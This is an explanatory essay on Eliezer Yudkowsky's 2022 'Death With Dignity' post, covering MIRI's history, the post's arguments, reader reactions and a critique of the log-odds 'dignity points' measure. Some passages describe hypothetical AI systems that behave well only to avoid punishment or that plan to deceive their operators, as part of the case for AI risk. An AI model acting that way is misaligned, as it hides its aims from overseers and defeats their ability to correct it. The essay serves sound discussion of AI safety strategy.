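# Dying with dignity: maximizing humanity's odds of survival when AI catastrophe seems nearly certain

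## What was proposed in April 2022, and against what background

In an online post on 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "dying with dignity", which meant working against the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) while expecting to fail. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, thought it nearly certain that AI would kill everyone. He urged people who agreed with him to stop pinning their hopes on survival and to work to improve humanity's very poor odds of it, however slightly. He meant nearly all of this, though the post's date, title and gallows humour left many readers unsure how serious he was.

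### Why MIRI's leaders expected to fail

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are, which is where most of the difficulty lies. Developers train a system by rewarding the outputs they like, but a system that gives friendly outputs in tests may have friendly aims, or it may have other aims that friendly outputs happen to serve for now. With a weak system, developers can find out which by using it and correcting what goes wrong. With a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every mental task, there may be nobody left to correct it. Two months after the post, Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022) gave 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, but it did not call alignment impossible. He wrote that ordinary human science could overcome all the difficulties given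 a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that humanity would get neither.

MIRI has worked on this problem for longer than any other organisation, but it was founded to bring smarter-than-human AI about sooner. Yudkowsky started it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. By MIRI's account, it spent the years from 2006 to 2012 largely on building a community, including the blog LessWrong, which grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. Mathematical research followed from 2013, and MIRI added a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017.

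MIRI's leaders cared most about the 2017 programme, which sought new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent produces today's models by automatically adjusting millions or billions of numbers, without anyone designing what goes on inside them. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of the trouble was speed, since he thought the field was working to a deadline and that slow enough progress amounted to failure.

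After MIRI's own research programme failed, its leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alternatives too, for reasons separate from that failure. As MIRI later put it, most alignment researchers were either working on questions peripheral to the core difficulties or assuming those difficulties away.

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions from a group of anonymous invitees in a chat that MIRI later released as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of a human mind.) He argued that even if the first company to build AGI were responsible and declined to run it at dangerous strength, somebody else would have the technology within three months or two years, then others, until it reached people who did not believe in the danger. The first company could prevent this only by using its own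 AGI to stop the others. That would require aligning a very powerful system in the short time available, which he thought was too hard.

One of the invitees objected that this sounded like a failure of coordination, since humanity could decline to build the AI. Yudkowsky replied that he had not been counting worlds in which humanity acts as a single mind, and that at any plausible level of cooperation the problem was technical. If a halt (an internationally enforced stop to the development of more powerful AI) is out of reach, survival depends on alignment research that MIRI's leaders already thought would come too late. MIRI did not change its mind about how far out of reach a halt was until 2023.

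### From a chat answer to a proposal

The phrase comes from the same conversation, in which an invitee asked how Yudkowsky would redirect the researchers in the room if he were their dictator. He first answered that he did not know. He saw no way out through hard work alone, so they could only hope for a "miracle" and prepare for it, which probably looked like "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline." The mainline is the course of events he considered most likely. By a miracle he meant that his picture of the world was wrong in some way that made survival easier, so a less misleading term is positive surprise.

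When someone asked what dying with more dignity would look like in practice, Yudkowsky offered only a few suggestions. Some AI companies might agree to publish less or to avoid racing one another, and national security officials might be able to persuade their foreign counterparts that stealing and running AGI code was as bad as a nuclear launch. On alignment itself, he asked what he was supposed to tell other people to try when he was not sure what to try himself.

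MIRI (2021) published the transcript on 11 November, and over the following months Yudkowsky repeatedly used the word "dignity" in written debates with other researchers. It became a rough measure of how competently people would fail. In one debate he imagined a developer whose AI has begun to behave well only because it has noticed which behaviour its operators would punish. If the operators congratulate themselves on the improvement, they die with little dignity. If they recognise the warning and back off, they still die, because in his view they could not fix the system and someone else would go ahead, but they do so with an unrealistic amount of dignity. In another debate he ranked ways of mishandling a safety test. Training an AI on the cases meant for checking it afterwards is bad, seeing it fail the check and carrying on is worse, and never having thought of checking is worse still.

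The LessWrong post "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", published on 1 April 2022, turned this habit of speech into advice. Most of it is a dialogue between Yudkowsky and an imagined questioner. Yudkowsky argued that humanity would not solve alignment in time, so people who saw this should stop hoping for survival as the reward for their work. They should aim instead to raise humanity's log-odds of survival, a measure on which doubling a minute chance counts as real progress. He called gains on this measure "dignity points". He also wanted people to avoid deceiving themselves or others about how bad things were, because only those who had stayed realistic would be able to use a positive surprise if one came.

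Yudkowsky's proposal rests on what he called the logistic success curve, an S-shaped graph of humanity's chance of survival against its preparedness (good research, careful companies, sensible governments). The curve is almost flat when preparedness is low, steep in the middle, and flat again when preparedness is high. People working in the middle can see the point of their work, since one good project might raise the chance of survival from 50 to 67 percent. At the low end, an equally good project might raise it from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, which rounds to nothing. Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, while he thought humanity was near the middle. By 2022 he thought it was far down at the low end, and he wanted a way of keeping score in which effort there would still count.

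### What was a joke

In the last exchange of the post, the questioner notices the date and asks whether all this is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, but then partly takes this back, calling it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate. A few lines earlier, he had explained that he wanted to leave an easy line of retreat for readers who might react badly. More than three years later, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares, opened with the post and still called it "ostensibly" an April Fool's Day joke.

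In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed, Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, said that as far as he knew, only the post's title and last answer were jokes. The title was a joke because neither expecting doom nor coping with that expectation is a strategy. The last answer was a joke because it pretended that the rest of the post was a joke. He said the rest stated Yudkowsky's views with no more exaggeration than usual and sincerely suggested that others adopt the same frame of mind.

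Bensinger then listed what a reader might take the title to mean and marked each item true or false. He called it obviously false that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk. He also marked as false the ideas that MIRI would require staff to think in terms of dignity or to refuse to cheer up if the news improved. He marked as true that the people with the most say over MIRI's decisions thought humanity's chance of success very low. This pessimism was not new. In 2014, if a newspaper paraphrased him correctly, Soares gave only a 5 percent chance of anyone programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose into double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where some of the key people in the field impressed him, and later came back down.

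The post did not mark a sudden loss of hope. Bensinger guessed that it came when it did because Yudkowsky and Soares, already quite gloomy, had gradually become gloomier, less sure which concrete actions would help, and more inclined to value candid public discussion.

### Five answers from inside MIRI

Bensinger also denied that everyone on MIRI's research team put the chance of success below 5 percent, and he had survey data to support this. In May 2021 he had sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Five respondents gave MIRI as their affiliation, and their answers to the relevant question were 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent.

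These five estimates cover more than the chance that AI kills everyone. The question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. That includes extinction, but also a future in which humanity survives under an AI that wastes most of what might have been possible. One respondent worried that the wording could even include worlds where nobody ever builds advanced AI. Another, who had answered 96 percent, said the figure might fall to 85 if careless developers who never cared what happened did not count as having "intended" something else.

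The answers still support Bensinger's point. Three of the five respondents left 30 percent or more for outcomes other than this failure, which is far from near certainty, and two were about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky's rhetoric. The answers are weaker evidence of what MIRI staff as a whole believed. About 17 people there received the survey, and Bensinger warned that the five might be more or less pessimistic than the rest. The median answer to the same question among all 44 respondents, at MIRI and elsewhere, was 30 percent, and even the least worried of the five gave more than double that. Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that failure was obvious did not reflect a consensus among people who worked on AI risk, and perhaps not even among his own colleagues.

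### How readers took it

The post drew more than 500 comments. One of the most prominent rejected it with an expletive and argued that helping humanity die with dignity is, emotionally, the same as giving up. Another reader wrote that the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because they now saw that no expert had the problem under control. Others were baffled that anyone had voted for it, and at least one was in tears. In his reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted for the sake of argument both the bleak forecast and the aim of raising the log-odds of survival. He objected only to the mindset, which he found depressing and therefore unlikely to serve that aim.

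Bensinger did not defend the wording strongly. He thought it helped some people and that many others should avoid it. When one reader explained how upsetting the word had become, he apologised and suggested that somebody write instructions for making a web browser replace "dignity" with something sillier. He added that Yudkowsky had probably not foreseen the reaction, since he had said much the same in November and it had caused little alarm.

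A complaint about substance was harder to answer, namely that researchers had not been told what to do if nearly every approach to alignment will fail and they should neither give up nor all go to work for MIRI. One commenter reported that this had left some people in the field feeling abandoned.

### The plans on the other side

Other people who worry about AI have proposed harm reduction instead. They assume that companies will build powerful AI in a hurry and with alignment unsolved, and they try to lower the risk under those poor conditions. They can do this without approving of the conditions, just as people can hand out clean needles without approving of heroin.

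MIRI's leaders think such a plan concedes the one point that matters. MIRI's stated view is that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. It now describes stopping AI development until somebody has solved alignment as the only reasonable response. This view leads easily to what may be called the normalization objection. When respected people publish a plan that leaves, say, a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, readers learn that serious people find that risk acceptable. The pressure to stop then weakens, which may do more harm than the plan's safeguards prevent.

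This objection raises the question of whether the pessimists have an alternative that avoids the fault they find in such plans. Dying with dignity is the obvious candidate, but it doesn't clearly avoid it. Yudkowsky also assumed in 2022 that the companies would go ahead. He counted it as a gain if they at least tried an alignment scheme with a 0.1 percent chance of working, and in his preface to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* he preferred a path where the world ends a year later to one where it ends at once. Both reduce harm within conditions he regarded as terrible, and he published far worse odds alongside them than most people proposing harm-reduction plans would.

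## The case for dying with dignity, and what it tells people to do

In the April 2022 post, the questioner keeps suggesting ways to respond to terrible odds (give up, pretend the odds are better, lie to the public, do something drastic), and Yudkowsky explains why each would make humanity even less likely to survive. He relies on five arguments. Some hold only if failure is nearly certain, while others would also hold for someone who thought survival quite likely.

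### A goal that registers small gains

The argument for dignity points is about motivation. People motivated only by survival will probably stop working when even doubling humanity's chance of survival leaves it tiny. Doubling that chance is still worthwhile, so they need a goal toward which it counts as progress.

Yudkowsky also said that anyone who helps humanity die with one more dignity point dies with a hundred points of their own. The number isn't serious, but the idea is that people can count on having helped even if they can't count on the world surviving. He didn't demand constant effort. He was working somewhat less hard himself by then, and thought it was all right to be kind to himself about it.

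All this assumes that doubling a tiny chance is worth years of someone's life, and readers disagreed about that. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who put the chance of success at about 30 percent, wrote that she might have quit the field if she had believed Yudkowsky's apparent odds. She would not sacrifice a large part of her present life for an astronomically small improvement in the future. Bensinger answered a similar objection by arguing that the long-term future was so much larger than a few pleasant years that even a 1 percent chance was far too high to justify giving up on it.

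Bensinger agreed that the chance could in principle become too small to bother with, but he didn't think anyone was near that point. Yudkowsky's post gives the chance only as "0%", which Bensinger read as low enough that people could make a lot of progress and still not reach double digits. He would have been shocked to learn that Yudkowsky meant one in a billion. The difference matters because a person might reasonably give up a career to raise the chance from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, but not to double a chance of one in a billion.

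### Planning for the likely world

In a hopeless situation, a researcher may be tempted to act on a convenient assumption that the evidence suggests is false. Their scheme for saving the world works only if the assumption is true. They reason that if it's false, everyone dies whatever they do, so they may as well act as though it's true. Yudkowsky's questioner makes this argument in terms of expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability) and says that all the value lies in the worlds where the scheme works.

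Yudkowsky replied that people who reason this way never do it only once. They run into another unpleasant fact, say again that they are dead anyway unless it's wrong, and assume it away too. If someone makes four independent assumptions, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four hold is 0.16 percent. They are then planning carefully for a world that almost certainly isn't the one they live in, and they may not have noticed, because few people count their assumptions. Yudkowsky thought that if the reasoning were ever valid, a person could use it exactly once in their life.

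The multiplication is less decisive than it looks. The assumptions may not be independent. An AI that is easy to understand may also be easy to correct, which would make it more likely that all the assumptions hold. More importantly, 0.16 percent isn't small compared with humanity's odds. If humanity's chance of survival is 0.1 percent, and a scheme is sure to work whenever its four assumptions hold, then pursuing it could more than double that chance. By Yudkowsky's measure, that would earn more than one dignity point.

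The argument depends on the claim that people overestimate how likely their plans are to work. Yudkowsky compared alignment to rocketry and computer security, where untested designs fail in ways their designers didn't foresee. He guessed that a plan that looked certain to work, even to him, might really have a 50 percent chance, and that one that seemed to have a 40 percent chance had essentially none. These rules of thumb have no data behind them, but such errors do compound. If each of the four 20 percent estimates should have been 5 percent, the chance that all four hold falls from 1 in 625 to 1 in 160,000.

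He thought such schemes usually also did harm. They take people and money away from work suited to the world we probably live in. And somebody who answers one objection with "otherwise we're doomed anyway" will probably answer the next one the same way, even if that one is that the scheme is dangerous.

An example appeared in the comments within days. A computer science student at MIT reported that the post had persuaded two people in a group of three friends, the student included, not to work on alignment. They reasoned that the work was hopeless if Yudkowsky was right, so their only hope was that he was wrong and the problem was easy or somewhat ridiculous. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose own proposals the post had dismissed as having no chance, replied that assuming the whole problem away was an extreme case of what Yudkowsky was criticising. A person can accept this criticism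 without sharing Yudkowsky's pessimism. Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he still thought that people who insist their hope "has to be" one particular thing very often doom themselves at the start.

### Being ready for a surprise

Yudkowsky allowed for hope, as long as nobody decided in advance what it would look like. He argued that if humanity survives from such a bad position, it will probably be through a positive surprise that nobody can predict. Using that surprise will require skilled people, working teams and an accurate view of everything else, and people who have spent years relying on a comforting assumption will have none of these ready. So people should prepare in the world as it appears to be, even though that world is probably lost.

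One commenter gave a political example of this. Electing a president who understood AI wouldn't solve alignment, but it would make a later urgent letter from scientists, like Einstein's to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, more likely to work. Bensinger concluded that researchers should prefer ideas that could succeed under many different circumstances. If an idea must depend on a surprise, it should depend on only one, and that one should be unusually likely.

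Yudkowsky warned against taking much comfort from this. When engineers are badly wrong about rocketry, the rocket usually blows up sooner than they expected, rather than reaching its target on half the fuel. He thought most surprises about AI would likewise make things harder, and he didn't expect a scare to make companies or governments suddenly careful.

This is the most speculative of the five arguments, because there is no way to check what surviving worlds look like. It also leaves out what may be the most likely good surprise, that alignment is much easier than Yudkowsky thinks. In that case, companies that never shared his worries might succeed with ordinary methods, and the pessimists' preparations would have made little difference. Preparation matters most if the surprise makes alignment solvable, but only by people who understand the problem well. Yudkowsky didn't estimate how likely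 that is compared with the easier case, but there is good reason to plan for it because extra effort could change the result.

The demand to stay realistic applies to pessimists too. At the end of the post, the questioner asks how to decide which mental world to live in, and Yudkowsky answers that only the truth should decide it. Someone who treats doom as settled and stops looking for evidence against it breaks this rule just as the optimist does.

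### Honesty

The questioner then proposes a kindly deception in which everyone is told that things are fine. The public would stay calm, donors would stay generous, and the people who knew the truth could work in peace.

Yudkowsky objected that if a hope of survival appeared late, many people would have to act together quickly, trusting whoever understood the situation. If those experts had spent years reassuring everybody, their listeners would have a false picture of the world and good reason not to believe the correction. More generally, when good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, not even other good people who want to cooperate with them. He also doubted that people who deceived others for their own good would stay honest with themselves.

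A commenter thought he had overstated this, because someone who mostly tells the truth still conveys information, listeners often fail to notice lies, and nobody would refuse to do business with a man for lying to his child about the death of the family dog. Another commenter replied that listeners need to know when a person would lie. If Yudkowsky would lie whenever the stakes were high enough, they couldn't trust anything he told them about AI, because he thinks the survival of humanity depends on it. This seems right, and it means that a reputation for lying does the most harm to the people with the most important reasons to lie.

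Yudkowsky's closing line about an April Fool's joke is hard to reconcile with this standard. One reader objected that the line was a lie if he really thought the situation was so desperate. Yudkowsky replied that a lie has to be intended to deceive, and that saying he was a teapot wouldn't count if everyone knew he wasn't. The reader asked what he thought everyone knew. Many readers plainly didn't know how desperate he thought things were, so the teapot comparison doesn't quite work.

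Yudkowsky recommended speaking out as well as refusing to lie. He wrote that he had tried for some time to avoid frightening people, and that it hadn't particularly helped. By 2022 he saw no remaining plans that a panic could spoil, and he guessed that if humanity survived, it would be partly because people had talked openly about the danger.

Another commenter recalled a less encouraging example. In 2014, people in the LessWrong community helped convince Elon Musk that AI was dangerous. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, but he also helped found OpenAI, which many people in that community regard as one of the most damaging things ever to happen in the field. They had warned that AI would be very powerful and could therefore be very dangerous, but some of the people who heard the warning seem to have acted mainly on the first part.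 This example weakens the case for telling as many people as possible, but not the case against lying.

### Why extreme acts are not worth it

Someone who believes the world is ending might do something terrible to prevent it. Yudkowsky assured readers that he was relatively safe to be near, writing, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." He reasoned that breaking his ethical rules could only be worthwhile if it would really save the world, and he knew of no extreme act that would.

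To explain why he expected such acts to fail, he used the example of robbing a bank to help the poor. Some people immediately think of the chance of getting caught, the cost of insuring banks, and what happens to a society in which everyone with a good cause does the same. Others see only the money reaching the poor, because they think reasoning about consequences means reasoning about the direct and obvious ones. He advised this second group to stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of good and bad behaviour.

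One commenter rejected this, arguing that only outcomes matter, not effort, so people should break the rules for even one extra chance in 100,000 of survival. Another reader answered that most people misjudge gains that small and systematically get even the sign wrong. An act that adds one chance in 100,000 helps only if its side effects, such as arrests, ruined reputations and lost cooperation, subtract less than that, and nobody can estimate them so precisely. Desperate people also badly want the answer to be positive, which can bias their estimates.

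The commenter's own suggestions supported the point. One was to give two researchers free access to methamphetamine and LSD, and to let one of them control an electrode wired to the pleasure centres of the other's brain. The commenter admitted the odds were low. Yudkowsky asked whether the plan really was to do the bad thing and then almost certainly have everybody die even if it worked. He added that such plans would damage the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for a real opportunity.

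This defeats the proposals people actually make, but not the commenter's principle. If someone found an extreme act that reliably did a great deal of good, Yudkowsky's argument would give them no reason to hold back, and he didn't claim that it would. The argument also weakens as the outlook improves, because an extreme act can achieve more when survival is a real possibility. Another commenter suspected that people often use side effects to justify a conclusion they already wanted, and stop looking for further effects once they reach it. That may well be true, but people who stop looking too early will usually do less damage if they keep to the rules.

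### What the view endorses

The post's most detailed example of useful work is the research of Chris Olah, a leader in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained AI system. Yudkowsky expected Olah's work, at its current rate of progress, to produce a highly speculative warning at best. He imagined somebody at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, finding signs that a system twenty days into its training might be planning to deceive its operators. Management asks what to do. The researcher doesn't know, because seeing that a system may want to kill people doesn't show how to build one that won't. The sign is uncertain, rival projects are close behind, and nothing would help anyway if the pessimists are right, so management carries on, and the sign soon disappears.

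Yudkowsky still counted the work as a gain. He thought it more dignified for humanity to die after managers had heard a warning and found reasonable-sounding excuses not to act than to die without a warning. He thought it less dignified if researchers tried to produce the warning but couldn't adapt their tools to the latest system in time, though that was still better than nobody having tried. Everyone dies in all three cases, so it isn't obvious how any of them improves the odds of survival. Yudkowsky partly explained the difference as how humanity would look on its tombstone. The better explanation is that a warning becomes valuable if something else goes right. If someone finds a fix, or a company is willing to stop, a laboratory that can detect the danger may be able to act in time.

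Yudkowsky defended MIRI's failed research in a similar way. He argued that until someone seriously attempted the central problem, nobody could rule out that a serious attempt would be enough to solve it. The alternative was to work on easier problems that gave an illusion of progress. He also valued understanding that fell short of a solution, such as knowing why an AI trained to appear friendly may not stay friendly in situations very different from its training.

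In the September 2021 chat he had named a more practical need: a team of trustworthy people who would work on large projects without publishing the results. He had a few ideas for experiments but no such team to run them. He thought any world lucky enough to get a positive surprise would probably need one to exploit it, so he wanted to build one straight away, though he wasn't sure how.

This left a newcomer with little to go on. When someone asked Yudkowsky how to enter the field at such a late hour, he replied that he had no advice and that it wasn't clear to him what would make a difference. Bensinger was more forthcoming, and in the comments he listed what he would mainly recommend:

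- Think more clearly, which includes having more open and honest conversations and building better models of the parts of the world that matter most.
- Help other relevant people, such as machine learning researchers and academic scientists, to think clearly and understand the situation.
- Find out why people disagree about the major questions, and get better at resolving those disagreements.
- Try to solve alignment, especially by new approaches. Bensinger thought the biggest obstacle was that nobody could see into current systems very well, so researchers should either learn to understand them or find methods that produce more understandable ones.
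- Consider which positive surprises are reasonably plausible, what early evidence of each would look like, and how to act on it.
- Build teams and skills in advance. His example was helping a group like Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, to become world-class at running machine learning experiments, so that the ability already exists if somebody has a breakthrough. Recruiting physicists, who might see the problem differently, would also count.

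Bensinger thought a crucial surprise was still most likely to come from alignment research, though he noted that Yudkowsky might disagree. An optimistic researcher could accept nearly everything on the list. Planning for surprises is the item that draws most on Yudkowsky's thinking, and even that would make sense to anyone unsure of their own forecasts.

### What it rules out

The prohibitions are more distinctive. Giving up fails by definition, because it does nothing to improve the odds. Yudkowsky also opposed public panic, because it would link belief in the danger with people who can't control their emotions, and so weaken everyone else who held that belief if a real hope appeared. He had no objection to a private breakdown, alone or with a trusted friend. The strategy also rules out deception, for the reasons already given, and desperate schemes, though it is easy to misjudge which schemes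 count as desperate.

A plan can be a long shot and still be acceptable. Yudkowsky said he was much more cheerful about Hail Mary plans (named after a desperate long pass in American football) if they did no great damage when they failed. The danger was that a failed gamble might destroy whatever chance remained. The commenter with the electrode had also suggested using propaganda to bring about coordinated action, such as halting the supply of advanced computer chips or deliberately setting computing back by a few years. Yudkowsky asked whether this would work, and whether the world would survive even if it gained three or six more years. In 2022 he evidently doubted both, though MIRI later campaigned for a halt.

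The same commenter then asked about making people more intelligent so that they might solve alignment. Yudkowsky didn't think humanity had time for that either, but he favoured starting anyway and said it seemed "a bit more dignified".

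## How the log-odds measure works, and where it misleads

Calling one effort "a bit more dignified" than another is a claim about humanity's odds of survival, because Yudkowsky defines a dignity point as a gain of one bit in the log-odds of survival. The post gives no figures for any actual project, so the definition mostly affects how people compare projects in their heads. It can mislead them when they are unsure how bad the odds are, because the post doesn't explain how to handle that uncertainty.

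### From probability to bits

If p is the probability of survival, the odds of survival are p divided by 1 − p. A probability of 50 percent gives even odds, and a probability of 0.1 percent gives odds of 1 to 999. The log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, here in base 2:

L(p) = log₂(p / (1 − p))

In base 2, doubling the odds of survival adds one bit. Going from 50 to 67 percent adds about one bit, because even odds become 2 to 1. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 percent also adds about one bit, as does going from 99.8 to 99.9 percent, which halves the odds of dying.

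Yudkowsky gave one bit to any project that doubles humanity's chance of survival. That is accurate when the chance is small, because odds and probability are then almost equal, but not when it is larger. Doubling a 50 percent chance would make survival certain, which would take infinitely many bits. His "0%" must also be rounded, because the log-odds of a probability of exactly zero are minus infinity, and no project could improve on them.

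The logistic success curve plots probability against log-odds. If log-odds are measured in bits, the curve's slope at any point is about 0.69 times p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50 percent and just under 0.001 at 0.1 percent, the curve is about 250 times steeper at 50 percent. Gaining a whole bit adds 16.7 percentage points from 50 percent and about 0.1 points from 0.1 percent. That ratio is closer to 170 because the slope changes over that interval.

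If the vertical axis shows log-odds instead of probability, the curve becomes a straight line and every bit looks the same size. This makes the measure useful for motivation, though *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a short online summary, warns that changing one's goals is risky.

### Averaging bits over uncertain cases

L(p) goes up whenever p goes up, so for a single choice judged by humanity's overall probability of survival, dignity points rank the options the same way probability does. They only change how big the differences look.

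The rankings can come apart when a person has several pictures of the world in mind and averages the bits across them. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that Yudkowsky is roughly right and survival has a 0.1 percent chance. They give the other 10 percent to a more hopeful picture in which the chance is 30 percent. Their overall probability of survival is 3.09 percent, nearly all of it from the hopeful picture. (All the numbers here are invented.)

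They can fund one of two projects. Project X doubles the odds of survival if the grim picture is right and does nothing otherwise. Project Y multiplies the odds by 1.5 if the hopeful picture is right and does nothing otherwise.

| | Expected gain in bits | Overall probability of survival | Gain in log-odds of the overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 0.90 | 3.09% to 3.18% | 0.04 bits |
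| Project Y | 0.06 | 3.09% to 4.00% | 0.39 bits |

X looks 15 times better than Y on expected bits, because it has a 90 percent chance of gaining a full bit and Y has only a 10 percent chance of gaining 0.58 of one. But Y adds about 0.9 percentage points to humanity's overall chance of survival, and X adds 0.09. The mistake comes from taking the log-odds separately in each picture and then averaging, not from logarithms themselves. A person who first works out the overall probability and then takes its log-odds prefers Y, as the last column shows.

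Y would still come out slightly ahead of X on probability even if it multiplied the odds by only 1.05 in the hopeful picture. With the original figures, X becomes the better choice only when confidence in the hopeful picture falls below about 1.1 percent.

A commenter on the post argued that people who want to raise the expected chance of survival have a reason to favour projects that work if their model is wrong and humanity is nearer the middle of the curve, whereas people counting bits don't, because each bit counts the same wherever humanity stands. The commenter wasn't persuaded by the measure, and suspected it was a way of justifying alignment work to people who thought that work almost hopeless.

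Averaging bits would very strongly support Yudkowsky's advice to plan for the likely world, but for a bad reason, since it gives a tenfold improvement in a hopeless world more credit than a much larger gain in probability elsewhere. His better argument was that people invent hopeful scenarios because they find them comforting. That is a good reason to distrust the 10 percent figure, but someone who has examined the figure and still believes it isn't assuming anything away by choosing Y.

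### The objection that the measure punishes learning

Another commenter objected that maximizing expected log-odds is incoherent. Coherence here means following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for rational choice between gambles. Under those axioms, only the final probability of each outcome matters, not the order in which the uncertainty is resolved. When the only outcomes are that humanity survives or dies, a coherent chooser who wants it to survive must prefer whatever makes survival more probable.

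The commenter compared two situations. In one, humanity has a flat 0.5 percent chance of survival. In the other, a fair coin decides whether the chance is 0.1 percent or 1 percent. The coin flip gives a higher overall chance of survival, 0.55 percent. But a 0.1 percent chance is worth about −10.0 bits and a 1 percent chance about −6.6, for an average of −8.3, while the flat 0.5 percent is worth −7.6. Anyone maximizing expected bits would therefore choose the flat 0.5 percent, even though it makes survival less likely.

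The same arithmetic gives people a reason not to find things out. Before the coin lands, a person who applies the formula to the overall 0.55 percent chance gets −7.5 bits. They know that once they look at the coin, their score will be −8.3 bits on average. Looking lowers their expected score by 0.8 bits, though it has no effect on humanity's prospects.

Someone who took the measure literally could even refuse a free test that would improve the chance of survival. Suppose the test would reveal which way the coin had landed, and either answer would let researchers multiply the odds of survival by 1.5. The overall chance of survival would rise from 0.55 percent to about 0.82 percent. But multiplying the odds by 1.5 adds only 0.58 bits, less than the 0.8 bits lost by looking, so the test would lower the score. Refusing it would be almost the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted, since he insists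 throughout the post on facing the facts.

Above 50 percent the fault reverses, because the log-odds curve bends the other way and spreading the possibilities out raises the average score. A person who thought survival very likely would gain bits on average just by learning more about the odds, even if they couldn't act on it.

The commenter allowed that the measure would be coherent if people used it only to evaluate policies from where they stand now, with one overall probability of success for each policy. But then it is equivalent to maximizing that probability, and the logarithm doesn't affect the choice. Otherwise, people have to decide which uncertainties to average over before taking the logarithm and which to average over after. The commenter asked whether uncertainty about a logical question should count differently from uncertainty about a quantum event. Much of the uncertainty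 about AI concerns how hard alignment is, which is presumably a fixed but unknown fact, and it isn't clear whether to average over it before or after taking the logarithm.

Vaniver, another commenter, suggested a simpler defence: people can measure something in a unit without trying to maximize the expected amount of it. Vaniver measured wealth in dollars but didn't value a second million as much as the first. Likewise, Yudkowsky could report progress in bits and still base decisions on probability. This defence keeps the measure coherent but doesn't explain why anyone should pursue bits at all.

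### Yudkowsky's reply from repeated betting

Yudkowsky answered that question by comparing survival to a gambler's bankroll. A bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling all your money and a 49 percent chance of leaving you with nothing returns an average of $1.02 for every dollar staked. But someone who stakes everything on it ten times in a row has only a 0.12 percent chance of having any money left. A gambler who expects more good bets later should stake only a fraction of the bankroll each time. The Kelly criterion, the standard formula for the fastest long-run growth, recommends staking 2 percent on a bet like this. A gambler who bets this way is in effect trying to increase the logarithm of their money.

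He thought that working for log-odds made sense for the same reason, given three conditions. People must expect later opportunities that will multiply the odds. They must not expect later opportunities that will add a fixed amount of probability regardless of what came before. And the series of opportunities must continue long enough to reach diminishing returns, which for money is where another dollar matters little and for survival is the upper part of the curve.

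Gains might multiply if the outcome depends on several stages. In *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2020), Adam Howes discussed a model that splits an extinction into stages, such as a disaster starting, spreading and then killing the last survivors. The probability of extinction is the product of the probabilities of the stages, so halving any one of them halves the total. Survival at long odds may have the same structure. It might require somebody to find a workable method of alignment, a leading company to be careful enough to use it, and its rivals to hold back in the meantime. If each of these has a 10 percent chance given the ones before, humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of survival, and doubling any one of the three chances adds about one bit to the log-odds of survival.

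If ten projects each double the odds in turn, starting from a 0.1 percent chance of survival, together they raise that chance to 50.6 percent. Without the first project, the other nine would raise it only to 33.9 percent. The first doubling adds about a tenth of a percentage point on its own, but almost 17 points when the other nine follow. If the later projects had each added a flat percentage point instead, the first doubling would still have added only a tenth of a point, which is why Yudkowsky needed his second condition.

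The comparison also helps explain why he disliked desperate gambles. Suppose a scheme has a 51 percent chance of doubling the odds of survival and a 49 percent chance of reducing them to zero. On its own, it raises humanity's chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.102 percent. But if nine more doublings follow, the final chance is about 26 percent with the gamble and 34 percent without it.

With these figures, declining the gamble is the better choice only if at least five doublings come later. If only three are coming, the gamble still gives a slightly better final chance (0.80 percent against 0.79), because the chance of survival stays too low for returns to diminish. Yudkowsky's third condition is therefore essential, and his own forecast makes it doubtful. In the post he expected a few more bits from a handful of projects, a lot more bad news, and then everybody's death.

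The commenter who had raised the coherence objection also argued that a person who expects to gain log-odds through a series of good bets should already be more optimistic. If you know that ten doublings of the odds are coming, your probability of survival today should be about 50 percent, not 0.1 percent. The commenter added, more tentatively, that somebody reasoning from concrete causes might not make this adjustment, since it wouldn't correspond to anything definite in their picture of the world.

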